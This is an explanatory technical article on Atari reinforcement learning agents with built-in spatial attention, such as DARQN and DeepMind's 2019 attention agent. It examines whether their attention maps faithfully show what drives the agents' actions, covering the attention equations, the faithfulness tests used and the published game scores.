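# Reinforcement learning agents with built-in spatial attention, and whether their attention maps explain what they do

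## How an attention map is supposed to explain an agent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Many agents use a neural network that takes in the picture on a screen and outputs an action. A person can learn little from the network's internal numbers about why the agent acted as it did. Some researchers have therefore built agents in which visual information must pass through an attention step, which gives every region of the image a weight. They lay these weights over the image as an attention map, bright where the weight is high and dark where it is low. They present the map as a built-in explanation because it appears to show where the agent "looks" on each frame. It is much harder to establish whether the map also shows what drives the agent's behaviour.

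### Playing Atari from pixels

Most of these agents play games from the Atari 2600, an early home console. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced the software platform that lets learning programs play these games. The agent receives the screen, a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels, and the changes in the score, which serve as its reward. It doesn't receive a list of objects or the rules of the game.

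*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) described a way of preparing frames that many later agents kept. The method converts each frame to greyscale, shrinks it, crops it to 84 by 84 pixels and gives the network the last four frames as a stack. A single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, but the network can infer velocity from several, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, so the stack works as a short-term memory.

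The agent's policy turns what it has observed into an action, or into probabilities over actions. Its value estimate predicts the reward the agent will collect from the present state onward. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) uses the term "actor-critic" for agents that have both, where the policy is the actor and the value estimate is the critic. A region of the screen can affect one of them and barely affect the other.

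A convolutional network sits between the image and these outputs. It slides small filters over the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. This produces a feature grid, a coarse grid with a vector of numbers in each cell. The network in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which follows the usual Atari design, has three layers. The filters are 8 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time in the first layer, 4 wide with a step of 2 in the second, and 3 wide with a step of 1 in the third. The network turns an 84-by-84 image into a 7-by-7 grid with 64 numbers in each cell.

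A cell's receptive field, the region of the image that can influence it, is larger than a 7-by-7 layout suggests. One cell of the last layer depends on a block 3 cells wide in the layer below, which depends on a block 8 cells wide in the layer below that. Those 8 cells together cover a width of 36 pixels in the image. A square of 36 by 36 pixels is about 18% of the frame, and the fields of neighbouring cells overlap by 28 pixels out of 36. Drawing a bright cell as a small square therefore understates how much of the frame may have influenced it.

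Games keep score on very different scales, so researchers convert scores into a human-normalised score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) gives the formula

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{A - R}{|H - R|}$$

where $A$ is the agent's average score, $R$ the score of random play and $H$ that of a human expert. Random play comes out at 0% and the human at 100%. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the usual reference values are 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the human, according to the list in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). An agent that averages 88.1 points thus gets 86.4 / 28.8, or 300%. The human end of the scale is rough: *The Arcade Learning Environment* notes that people often play without trying to maximise their score, and that they bring prior knowledge which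 a general program lacks. The measure is still useful for checking that an attention step has not made an agent play worse. It carries no information about whether the agent's map is right.

### From a query to a weighted sum

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) gave attention its now standard form, an operation on query, key and value vectors. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) applies that form to Atari frames, and its equations are a convenient guide to the steps.

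The network first computes two vectors for every grid cell. The key describes the cell for the purpose of matching, and the value holds the content that the cell can pass on. Another part of the agent produces a query, a vector of the same length as the keys. (Mott and colleagues compute it from the agent's memory of earlier frames, without the current one.) The agent then takes the inner product of the query with each key: it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. For the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ this gives a raw score

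$$\tilde{A}_{i,j} = \sum_{l} q_l K_{i,j,l}$$

which is high where key and query match. A function named softmax turns the raw scores into weights. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total:

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(\tilde{A}_{i,j})}{\sum_{i',j'} \exp(\tilde{A}_{i',j'})}$$

All the weights are then positive and add up to 1. Suppose a frame has only four cells, with raw scores 3.56, 2.30, 1.39 and 0. Their exponentials are about 35, 10, 4 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 50, gives weights of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, which make up the attention map.

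Finally the agent multiplies each value vector by its cell's weight and adds the results over the whole grid:

$$a_c = \sum_{i,j} A_{i,j} V_{i,j,c}$$

The outcome $a$, which Mott and colleagues call the answer, is a single vector for the whole frame. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so it would not preserve where things were in the frame. They therefore append a fixed code for each cell's position to its key and value. Their agent also sends four queries per frame, each with its own map and answer.

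This is soft attention, which blends all cells in proportion to their weights. Hard attention selects some cells or patches and discards the rest. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), a paper on captioning photographs, tried both. In the hard version, the model draws one location at random according to the weights. In the soft version, it takes the weighted average, which makes the whole model smooth, so ordinary gradient descent can train it. A weight therefore means different things in the two versions. *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* (2021) describes a hard attention weight as the probability that a location is the right place to focus, and a soft attention weight as the location's relative importance.

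Hard and soft attention also differ in how their maps can be read as explanations. Hard attention passes on no content from the cells it discards. Under soft attention, even the darkest cell contributes something, because softmax never produces an exact zero, and how much it contributes depends on more than its weight.

### The designers' argument and its older rival

The case for reading the map as an explanation rests on the weighted sum. If the current frame can reach the policy only through this sum, the sum is a bottleneck. In the agent of Mott and colleagues, the feature grid has 27 by 20 cells with 120 learned numbers in each value vector, or 64,800 numbers in all. The four answers together hold 736, including the position codes. With so little room, the agent does best to put its weight on the cells that help it play, and cells with a weight near zero add almost nothing. On this argument,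 the weights show what the agent acted on. Mott and colleagues write in their abstract that the attention output allows "direct observation of the information used by the agent to select its actions", but they later grant that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story".

The alternative is a post hoc saliency map, an importance map that a separate method computes after training. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 32 works that produce saliency maps for agents: 15 use attention, 10 disturb the input and 7 follow gradients back through the network. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, gave the best-known method of the disturbing kind. They blur a small region of the current frame, run the agent on the blurred frame, and measure how far the policy's raw outputs $\pi_u$ move:

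$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

Here $I$ is the sequence of frames so far, and $I'$ is the same sequence with the blur applied to the last frame. Repeating this across the frame gives one map, and doing the same for the value estimate gives a second. With an 80-by-80 input and a blur every 5 pixels in each direction, this takes 256 extra runs of the network per frame, whereas an attention map needs none.

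A blur map measures how much the agent's output changes when part of the picture is blurred, whereas an attention map shows a setting inside the agent, from which a reader has to infer the effect on the output. But the game would never produce a blurred frame, so the agent's response to one may be a poor guide to normal play. Mott and colleagues add that disturbing the input cannot reveal decisions that depend on something being absent from the frame. Post hoc maps have had more formal testing than their informal use suggests. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five methods on agents for four games. They checked whether the maps depend on what the agent has learned, and degraded the input to measure the maps' fidelity to the agent's reasoning.

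### What a bottleneck guarantees

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human observer, and faithful if it correctly shows what drives the agent's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that an explanation can have one property without the other. Their paper is about language models, but the distinction also applies to agents. They imagine a system that marks random content words as important when its answer is right, and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the markings have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject the idea that a model is interpretable simply because it was designed to be, and argue that this claim needs the same tests as any post hoc method. Plausibility is especially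 easy to mistake for faithfulness in an attention map on an Atari game, because there are few objects on the screen and most of them matter to the game, so a bright spot on the ball looks right however the agent uses it.

A bottleneck limits the information that the policy receives, but it does not separate the part that changes the action from the rest. The policy may respond to some channels of the answer and not to others. Where one answer feeds both the policy and the value estimate, a cell may be bright because the value estimate depends on it, even though the next action would be the same without it. Greydanus and colleagues found that the regions that mattered to their agents' policies were generally very different from those that mattered to the value estimates.

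The limit on access also holds only to the extent that the agent has no bypass, meaning a route by which information reaches the policy without showing in the current attention map. The most common bypass is memory. An agent that stored an enemy's position ten frames ago can dodge it now, even if the map is dark at that spot. Mott and colleagues' agent has such a memory, and it also receives its previous action and reward. It has a second memory below the attention step, inside the network that makes the feature grid, so a bright cell can contain information from earlier frames. Stacking frames causes a milder version of the problem, because the map is displayed over the latest frame but each cell combines information from four frames.

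### Four cells

Even without any bypass, the weights can mislead, because each term in the sum is a weight times a value and the map shows only the weight. Suppose the value of each of the four cells above is a single number.

| Cell | Weight on the map | Value | Contribution to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.02 | 20 | 0.40 |

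The answer is 0.49, and 0.40 of it comes from cell D, which looks dark on the map. An observer would report that the agent was attending to A. If the policy fires a shot whenever the answer exceeds 0.3, D alone determines whether it fires. If the threshold is 0.05, either A or D would be enough by itself. Both policies are compatible with the same map and answer, so the attention weights and the contributions are not enough to tell which cells the agent's action depended on.

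Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, showed that the problem occurs in trained networks. They studied BERT, a language model, and compared the attention weights with the lengths of the weighted vectors being summed. Separator marks and punctuation had very large weights but contributed little, because their vectors were short. This is the opposite of cell D, since a bright spot contributes almost nothing. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example for dark spots, in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 counts for twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1.

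How often this happens depends on how much the values vary in size. For D to outweigh A, its value has to be more than 35 times as large as A's, because its weight is 35 times smaller. In BERT, the lengths of the value vectors typically fell between 0.78 and 1.22 times their average, and in the most variable part of the network the longest was about 13 times the shortest. Spreads of that size would distort a map without reversing its ranking, as happens in the four-cell example. Figures from a language model need not hold for a game-playing agent, so finding out requires measuring the agent's values along with its weights.

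### Ways to test a map

Such checks have been rare. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that were based on some kind of saliency map. Three of the claims came with an experiment, but none of the nine based on attention maps did.

One kind of test removes the unattended cells. The researcher sets the small weights to zero, rescales the others to add up to 1 again, and lets the agent keep playing. With a cut-off at a tenth of the largest weight, cell D disappears and the answer drops from 0.49 to 0.09, so the test would show that the map is misleading. If the agent plays as well as before, it didn't need the dark cells, which is evidence that the map is faithful. This is weaker evidence about the bright cells, since an agent that played entirely from memory would also keep its score. Removing bright cells instead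 can also mislead. Without A, and after rescaling, the answer jumps to 1.40, although A had contributed only 0.07. The increase comes from D, whose weight more than triples in the rescaling.

A researcher can also alter the image by pasting in an enemy, moving the ball or erasing an object. If the action changes, the agent uses that object, and the researcher can check whether the map was bright there. For the objects tested, this is the most direct evidence of use, and so of faithfulness. Atrey and colleagues go further by changing the state of the game itself, so that the altered frames remain ones the game could produce. In Breakout, their post hoc maps were bright at a gap in the bricks, as if the agent had learned to aim for such gaps, but the bright spot did not reliably follow when they shifted the bricks sideways. In Amidar, a maze game, they altered the displayed score. The agent's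 reward fell by amounts that depended on the kind of alteration, while the brightness of the score on the map hardly changed. They did not run these experiments on attention maps, but the method would suit them equally well.

The third option is to leave the image alone and change the map, replacing the attention weights with, for example, uniform or shuffled ones, and check whether the action stays the same. Swapping the weights of A and B still gives 0.49, although the brightest cell is now a different one. If many different maps lead to the same action, no single one of them can be the reason for it. Language model researchers have long disputed whether this disqualifies attention as an explanation. If the action does change, the weights matter to the output, which is necessary but not sufficient for the map to be a faithful explanation.

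None of these tests settles the question alone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, since researchers can assess it only through proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results. Jacovi and Goldberg advise asking how faithful an explanation is for a particular task and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. For Atari agents, that means assessing faithfulness game by game.

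A different kind of test measures how well the agent's map overlaps with where people look while they play. A good match shows only that the map is plausible, because people's eye movements contain no information about the agent's computation. A poor match is not evidence that the map is unfaithful either. Greydanus and colleagues studied a strong agent for Pong, a table-tennis game, whose output while it lined up a shot depended on its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. They attributed this to the game's fully predictable movements. A human player would presumably watch the ball, so a faithful map of that agent would have matched human gaze poorly.

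## Recurrent agents that query the frame: from DARQN to DeepMind's 2019 agent

*Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network* (Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues, 2015) introduced one of the first Atari agents with an attention step. The agent is a modified version of the deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind developed to learn Atari games from pixels. DQN chooses actions without a separate policy. It predicts the reward that will follow each available action, called the action's Q-value, and nearly always takes the action with the highest one. It receives only the last four frames, so it can't take account of anything older.

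Hausknecht and Stone had already tried to remove that limit. They replaced one layer of DQN with a long short-term memory (LSTM), a layer that carries a state from one time step to the next and learns what to keep in it. Their agent, DRQN, receives one frame at a time and did not score systematically better than DQN. Sorokin and colleagues added an attention step between DRQN's image network and its LSTM to make DARQN. They wanted a smaller, faster network that would also let researchers see where the agent was focusing.

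### How the memory sets the weights

DARQN's image network turns one greyscale frame of 84 by 84 pixels into the usual grid of 7 by 7 cells, with 256 numbers in each cell. Let $v_t^i$ be the vector for cell $i$ at time $t$, and $h_{t-1}$ the LSTM's output after the previous frame. A small network combines the two into a raw score, and softmax turns the 49 scores into weights:

$$g(v_t^i, h_{t-1}) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(u^\top \tanh(A v_t^i + W h_{t-1} + b) + c\right)$$

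Training sets $A$, $W$, $u$, $b$ and $c$, and $Z$ is the total that makes the weights add up to 1. The LSTM's output does the job of a query here. It is the same for all 49 cells, and it changes which of them score highly, although DARQN adds it to the cell's vector instead of taking an inner product. The agent then forms the weighted sum

$$z_t = \sum_{i=1}^{49} g(v_t^i, h_{t-1})\, v_t^i$$

and passes these 256 numbers to the LSTM, which updates its state and produces $h_t$. A final layer computes the Q-values from $h_t$, and the same $h_t$ sets the weights on the next frame.

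All information from the current frame therefore passes through the weighted sum, but the LSTM's memory also carries information from earlier frames. This bypass matters more in DARQN than in a design that stacks frames. In Breakout, DARQN can get the ball's speed only from the LSTM's state, which the map doesn't show. DARQN also has Q-values and no separate policy, which further complicates reading the map. Training fits the overall level of the Q-values, but the action depends only on which is highest, so a cell that raises them all equally can get a large weight without affecting the next move.

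### Drawing one cell at random

The hard version of DARQN treats the same 49 weights as probabilities, uses them to draw one cell, and passes only that cell's vector to the LSTM. Ordinary gradient descent can't train this random draw, so Sorokin and colleagues used REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes random choices more likely when they turn out well.

To judge how well a choice turned out, they trained a small extra network to produce a prediction, $G_t$, of the target used in Q-learning. This target, $Y_t$, is the reward just received plus the discounted best Q-value at the next frame. A cell should become more likely when the target comes out above the prediction. The update they print is

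$$\Delta\theta \propto \nabla_\theta \log \pi_g(i_t \mid v_t, h_{t-1})\,(G_t - Y_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the attention network's parameters, $i_t$ for the cell drawn and $\pi_g$ for the probabilities. The difference at the end is the wrong way round: taken literally, it would favour cells that did worse than predicted. Their text describes the intended behaviour correctly, so this is probably a slip in the formula.

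These updates are noisy, so Sorokin and colleagues used the soft weighted sum instead of the drawn cell half the time. They also started the hard agent's image network from the weights of a soft agent they had already trained, so the hard agent didn't have to learn to process images from scratch while attending to one cell at a time.

An agent that keeps only one of the 49 cells still receives information from about 18% of the frame, because each cell's receptive field is that large, as in the usual Atari network.

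### DARQN's scores

Sorokin and colleagues trained each agent for 5 million steps and evaluated it 100 times along the way. The table gives the best of the 100 evaluations, in raw game points.

| Game | Soft DARQN | Hard DARQN | DRQN | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 7,263 | 3,005 | 1,421 | 1,284 |
| Gopher | 5,356 | 2,510 | 3,512 | 1,976 |
| Tutankham | 197 | 128 | 181 | 197 |
| Space Invaders | 650 | 558 | 571 | 916 |
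| Breakout | 11 | 20 | 72 | 241 |

Sorokin and colleagues claim in their abstract that DARQN outperforms DQN, but the soft agent did so on only two of the five games, Seaquest and Gopher. It tied on Tutankham and lost on the other two. The hard agent never learned to surface in Seaquest, where a submarine shoots at enemies and has to surface regularly for oxygen. They attribute this to REINFORCE's tendency to settle on a strategy that is only locally optimal.

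On Breakout the soft agent scored 11 points, about 32% on the human-normalised scale, while DQN scored 241, about 831%. Sorokin and colleagues suspected that the low score came from how they trained the memory, since each training sample ran the LSTM for only four steps from a blank state. When they repeated the experiment with ten steps, scores improved somewhat, but both versions of DARQN still scored below DQN.

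Memory training can't be the whole explanation, because DRQN had the same four-step training and reached 72. Something about the attention step probably accounts for the rest, most likely the weighted sum, although the DARQN paper did not test this. The sum greatly reduces the number of parameters. For Seaquest, DQN has 1,693,362 and soft DARQN has 845,171. About 1.6 million of DQN's are in a single layer, which connects each of the 3,136 numbers in its feature grid to each of 512 units. DARQN avoids those connections by summing over the grid, but separate connections for every cell let DQN distinguish a ball on the left from a ball on the right. In DARQN, a ball produces much the same vector in either place, and the LSTM receives no record of which cell had the weight. To get the paddle under the ball, the agent would have to infer the ball's position from whatever scenery was in the same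 cell.

Sorokin and colleagues also published images of the attention weights laid over the game, which they offer as insight into the logic of the agent's behaviour. In Breakout, the soft agent's bright region follows the path of the ball. In Seaquest, it covers the oxygen gauge and nearby enemies, then moves to the submarine as the submarine rises. These are sensible places to look, but the soft agent had the lowest Breakout score in the table. Even if its Breakout map correctly shows what information reached the agent, the agent used that information poorly.

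### One time step of the 2019 agent

A year later, *Learning to predict where to look in interactive environments* (2016) also added soft attention to a deep Q-network for Atari. In 2019, Mott and colleagues at DeepMind tested the idea on a much larger scale, training an agent with attention on 57 games. Later work calls this agent S3TA. It differs from DARQN in three main ways. It has separate outputs for the policy and the value estimate, sends four queries instead of one, and keeps track of position.

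The agent takes in a full colour frame and processes it in the following stages.

| Stage | Size |
|---|---|
| Colour frame | 210 × 160 × 3 |
| Feature grid after the convolutions | 27 × 20 × 64 |
| Output of the convolutional LSTM | 27 × 20 × 128 |
| Keys (8 learned channels, 64 for position) | 27 × 20 × 72 |
| Values (120 learned channels, 64 for position) | 27 × 20 × 184 |
| Queries | 4 × 72 |
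| Attention maps | 4 × 27 × 20 |
| Answers | 4 × 184 |
| State of the policy LSTM | 256 |

In the first stage an image network, the "vision core", reads the frame $X(t)$ together with its own state from the previous step:

$$O_{\text{vis}}(t),\ s_{\text{vis}}(t) = \text{vis}_\theta\big(X(t),\ s_{\text{vis}}(t-1)\big)$$

The vision core has three convolutional layers according to the main text, but two according to the appendix. The appendix's layers have filters of width 8 and 4 and strides of 4 and 2, so neighbouring grid cells are 8 pixels apart. The layers feed a convolutional LSTM, which keeps a separate state for each cell and updates it from the cell's neighbourhood, whereas an ordinary LSTM keeps its state as one flat vector.

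The agent splits the 128 output channels into 8 for the keys and 120 for the values, and adds the same 64 position channels to both. Meanwhile a small network $Q_\psi$ turns the policy LSTM's previous state into four queries:

$$q^1, \dots, q^4 = Q_\psi\big(s_{\text{LSTM}}(t-1)\big)$$

Each query then goes through the scoring, softmax and weighted sum already described, which gives four answers, $a^1$ to $a^4$.

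Finally, the four answers and the four queries go to the policy LSTM:

$$o(t),\ s_{\text{LSTM}}(t) = \text{LSTM}_\phi\big(a^1,\dots,a^4,\ q^1,\dots,q^4,\ s_{\text{LSTM}}(t-1)\big)$$

The equation leaves out the previous action and previous reward, which are also inputs, and the small networks before and after the LSTM. The agent computes its action probabilities and value estimate from the output $o(t)$.

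Two of these steps affect what the attention map covers. The agent produces its queries before the frame arrives, so they can't contain any information from it. Passing them to the policy LSTM therefore doesn't let information from the current frame bypass the attention, and it gives the LSTM the query behind each answer.

The convolutional LSTM is a bigger problem. The layers listed in the appendix imply that each cell can be influenced by only a 36-by-36-pixel square of the current frame, about 4% of this larger frame. But the LSTM's filters are three cells wide, so information in its state can also move one cell further at every step. In ten steps it can travel 80 pixels, half the width of the screen. Because the agent repeats each action four times and sees only every fourth frame, ten steps last about two-thirds of a second. A bright cell may therefore hold information about something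 that was on the other side of the screen moments before, and the map will show that information at the cell's position.

Lovering (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the agent for a reproducibility challenge and published short code for these steps. The code follows the same order, computing queries from the policy LSTM's previous output and applying a separate softmax over the grid for each query. Lovering gives no scores, so the rebuild supports the description of the mechanism but not any claim about how well the agent plays.

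### Putting position back

Mott and colleagues use the 64 position channels to restore the information about place that DARQN's weighted sum lost. These channels never change during training or play. Each channel is a product of two waves, one running down the grid and one across it. One of them, for example, has the form

$$S_{i,j,(u,v)} = \cos(\pi u i / h)\,\cos(\pi v j / w)$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the row and column, $h$ and $w$ are the height and width of the grid, and $u$ and $v$ set how fast the waves oscillate. They use four cosine and four sine waves in each direction, which makes 8 × 8 = 64 products.

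One wave would not be enough. In the vertical direction, a wave with $u = 1$ has the value 1 at the top of the grid, 0 halfway down and −1 at the bottom. The answer's position channel is 0 if a query puts all its weight on an enemy halfway down, and also 0 if it splits its weight equally between an enemy at the top and one at the bottom, so the policy could not distinguish the two situations. A wave with $u = 2$ has the values 1, −1 and 1 at the same places, so its channel is −1 for the single enemy and 1 for the pair. With 64 channels the answer can describe in quite some detail where the weight fell, but it is still an average and gets harder to decode as the weight spreads.

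Because the position channels appear in the keys as well as the values, a query can search by content or by location. To search by content, it can have zeros in its 64 position channels and use its 8 content channels to match, for example, anything that looks like a ghost. The weight then falls on the ghost wherever it is, and the answer's position channels give its location. To search by location, a query can have zeros in its content channels and select a fixed place on the screen, and the answer's content channels then describe whatever is there. Trained queries can mix the two, for instance to find enemies in the top left corner.

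### Separating "what" from "where"

Because a raw score is a sum over channels, it splits into a part from content and a part from position. Mott and colleagues call them "what" and "where":

$$\text{what}_{i,j} = \sum_{l=1}^{8} q_l K_{i,j,l} \qquad \text{where}_{i,j} = \sum_{l=1}^{64} q_{8+l}\, S_{i,j,l}$$

Softmax exponentiates the sum of "what" and "where", so before normalisation a cell's weight is $e^{\text{what}}$ times $e^{\text{where}}$. They subtract "where" from "what" at every cell and cap the difference at $\pm\log 10$, where one factor is ten times the other. Then they multiply by the attention weight, so that only attended cells show up, and colour the result red where the content part was larger and blue where the position part was larger.

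"Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents" demonstrates the method on Enduro, a racing game. One query scans the horizon for cars, relying about equally on content and position, and relies more on content once it is tracking a car. Another relies mostly on position and covers the strip of road ahead of the player. A third relies mostly on content and attends to the player's car and the score.

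The colours can mislead because adding the same number to every raw score doesn't change the softmax weights. A part of the query can therefore be large everywhere and still have no effect on where the weight falls. For example, if two cells each have a content part of 5, and their position parts are 2 and 0, their scores are 7 and 5 and their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Removing the content part would leave the weights unchanged, so only position affects how the weight is split between the cells. Yet both cells come out red, because "what" exceeds "where" by 3 in one and by 5 in the other. Subtracting each part's average over the frame before comparing them would fix this. Nothing in the training discourages such constant offsets, so the red and blue maps are safest to read where the colour changes between cells in the same frame.

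### Scores on 57 games

Mott and colleagues compared their agent with two agents that have no bottleneck. Both use a deeper image network, and one adds a 256-unit LSTM. The agents trained separately on each game.

| Agent | Median human-normalised score | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, no attention | 284.5% | 1479.5% |
| LSTM, no attention | 45.0% | 1222.0% |
| Attention | 407.1% | 1649.0% |

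Attention beat the feedforward agent on 26 games, lost on 26 and tied on 5, although its median score was clearly higher. The published medians differ slightly from the medians of the listed scores by game, which are 401.1%, 275.0% and 26.2%. The published figures look like medians over 56 games, with one low-scoring game missing.

The LSTM agent is a weak baseline. It scored below 10% on 20 of the 57 games, including 2.0% on Pong, where the other two agents both reached 118.1%. An agent with a good image network and a memory ought to learn Pong, so it probably failed to train properly on many games. Its median is therefore poor evidence that attention improves an agent with memory. The feedforward agent is a more useful comparison, though it has a different image network from the attention agent and lacks its memory as well as its bottleneck.

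The attention agent's large wins and large losses are both striking.

| Game | Feedforward | LSTM | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 50.9% | 2.7% | 1138.9% |
| Berzerk | 39.8% | 353.6% | 1844.3% |
| Seaquest | 8.5% | 0.6% | 546.5% |
| Battle Zone | 151.9% | 216.2% | 2.1% |
| Chopper Command | 5885.2% | 8622.1% | 12.3% |
| Kangaroo | 178.9% | 174.1% | 0.6% |
| Tennis | 307.4% | 153.5% | 0.7% |

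Some of the attention agent's low scores have little to do with attention. On Pitfall and Venture, all three agents had the same score, close to zero. But on the last four games in the table, agents without a bottleneck did well and the attention agent hardly learned to play. One of those four, Battle Zone, was also among the six games on which Mott and colleagues tuned their settings.

A conference reviewer of the paper by Mott and colleagues was puzzled that an agent with attention could do worse than one without, since it can always spread its weight uniformly. Uniform weights are not much of a fallback in practice, because each of the 540 cells then contributes 1/540 of its value vector, and the answer blurs a single bullet into the rest of the screen. The agent may also have trouble learning where to attend. It finds out that a region is worth attending to by earning reward after attending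 to it, which is hard if it rarely does so by chance. Both are reasonable guesses, but neither explains why the agent with attention did worse on Kangaroo and not on Berzerk.

Another reviewer asked whether the learned attention indicated why the agent fails on games such as Chopper Command. That would be a good test of a built-in explanation, because a person looking at a failing agent's maps has a definite question to answer. But the paper's main examples, such as Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Enduro and Space Invaders, are games the agent plays well above human level.

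Mott and colleagues also trained single agents on all the games at once. These scored much lower, and attention gave no advantage: the median score was 31.7% for the feedforward version and 26.4% for the attention version. Overall, the scores support the claim that an agent with a tight bottleneck can compete with ordinary agents of its time on many games, but they were soon surpassed. In March 2020, *Agent57* (Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 games.

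### Queries that ignore the agent's state

Mott and colleagues call their attention "top-down" because the queries come from the agent's memory of the game so far. To test whether this matters, they trained two more agents in which the vision core alone controls the attention weights. One uses the same four learned queries on every frame. The other has no queries and sets each cell's weight by the length of its key vector. They trained all three designs for 2 billion steps on each of seven games. The last column below shows the full agent's scores from the main experiment.

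| Game | Fixed queries | Key length | Queries from the agent's state | Same design, main experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 225.7% | 547.5% | 903.6% | 1138.9% |
| Asteroids | 88.0% | 126.4% | 541.1% | 626.3% |
| Berzerk | 285.3% | 334.1% | 1153.9% | 1844.3% |
| Enduro | 274.8% | 274.5% | 274.7% | 275.0% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 198.4% | 199.6% | 414.3% | 442.8% |
| Seaquest | 1435.9% | 49.4% | 28.2% | 546.5% |
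| Space Invaders | 1798.1% | 2395.2% | 3512.8% | 3668.0% |

The paper says that agents without top-down queries do significantly worse on six of the seven games and much better on Seaquest. Its own figures show a drop on only five games, since the three designs are level on Enduro. On those five, agents with top-down queries score between about 1.5 and 6 times as high as the alternatives.

On Seaquest, the fixed queries scored about 50 times as high as the full agent. Mott and colleagues suggest that the game needs little sequential decision-making because its enemies follow a set pattern. The last column makes this result harder to interpret, because the full agent scored 546.5% on Seaquest in the main experiment and 28.2% here, a far larger gap than on any other game in the table. Compared with the higher figure, the fixed queries still score 2.6 times as high, but the agent that uses key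 length scores well below the full agent instead of above it. Since the same design's score can differ nearly twentyfold between two experiments, several training runs per game are needed before the result can be attributed to the nature of the game.

One of the reviewers also pointed out that the comparison changes two things. Queries from the agent's state contain information about the task as a whole and vary over time, while the fixed ones do neither. The reviewer proposed a control in which the attention mask depends only on the time step. The design of the weaker agents partly answers this objection. They keep the convolutional LSTM, so their keys depend on the past and their attention can shift over time even when the queries don't. But an event on one side of the screen can't quickly affect their attention on the other, because the convolutional LSTM passes information only one cell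 per step. The advantage therefore more likely comes from the influence of the wider game situation, though the proposed control would have tested this more cleanly.

State-based queries also make the maps harder to interpret. With fixed queries, the vision core's output completely determines the map, so explaining why a cell is bright requires examining only that output. In the full agent, the map also depends on the 256 numbers in the policy LSTM's state, so the same output can give different maps at different moments. Part of the reason a cell is bright lies in that state, which the map does not show.

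## Do the 2019 agent's maps show what it acts on?

Mott and colleagues tested their attention maps, which few designers of such agents had done by 2019. Their three tests make it likely that, in a handful of games, the bright cells supply most of the information the agent uses from the current frame. Their more interesting claims, that the maps show the agent planning routes and setting traps for moving objects, rest almost entirely on watching the agent play.

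### Players, paths and trip wires

The agent has four attention heads, each with its own query, map and answer. Mott and colleagues lay each head's map over the frame and look for patterns that recur across games. In the most common pattern, the maps are bright on things that matter to the task, such as the player's character, enemies, power-ups and the displayed score. They say the maps are bright on the score because it is important to the value estimate.

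In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, both maze games seen from above, the attention weight lies along the corridors that lead away from the player's character. Mott and colleagues interpret this as the agent scanning its possible routes for ghosts or other enemies. They report that when a ghost is in the way, the agent produces or follows a different path.

They also describe "trip wires", bright spots at places that a moving object is about to reach. In Space Invaders, where the player's ship has to dodge falling bullets, the map has a spot on each side of the ship. When a bullet enters one, the ship moves the other way. In Breakout, the weight is at first spread loosely around the ball, then narrows to a point on the ball's path. When the ball reaches that point, the paddle moves towards the ball. They say the agent learns how much time it needs to react and places the spot far enough away to allow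 for it.

| Reading | Games shown | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Maps are bright on the player, enemies, power-ups and score | Most games | Frames and videos; a pasted enemy in Seaquest |
| The agent scans future paths | Ms. Pac-Man, Alien | Frames and videos; a comparison by eye with blur maps in Ms. Pac-Man |
| The agent sets trip wires | Breakout, Space Invaders, Enduro | Frames and videos only |

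The trip wires matter most to the case for built-in attention. Blurring an empty patch of background changes almost nothing, so a blur map would be dark there even if the agent were relying on the patch being empty, whereas an attention map can be bright there. Mott and colleagues claim this as an advantage over methods that disturb the input, but they did not test whether the agent relies on the empty patches that its attention map highlights.

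These observations could have two other explanations. Any competent Breakout agent has to start moving its paddle when the ball gets close, so the ball would reach a bright spot shortly before the paddle moved whether or not the spot triggered the movement. Softmax also makes each head's weights sum to 1 on every frame, even if nothing on the screen is useful to it. The head could put that weight on an empty patch without doing harm, much as BERT gave large weights to separator marks that contributed little. The spots in Space Invaders follow the ship, which counts against the second explanation but not the first.

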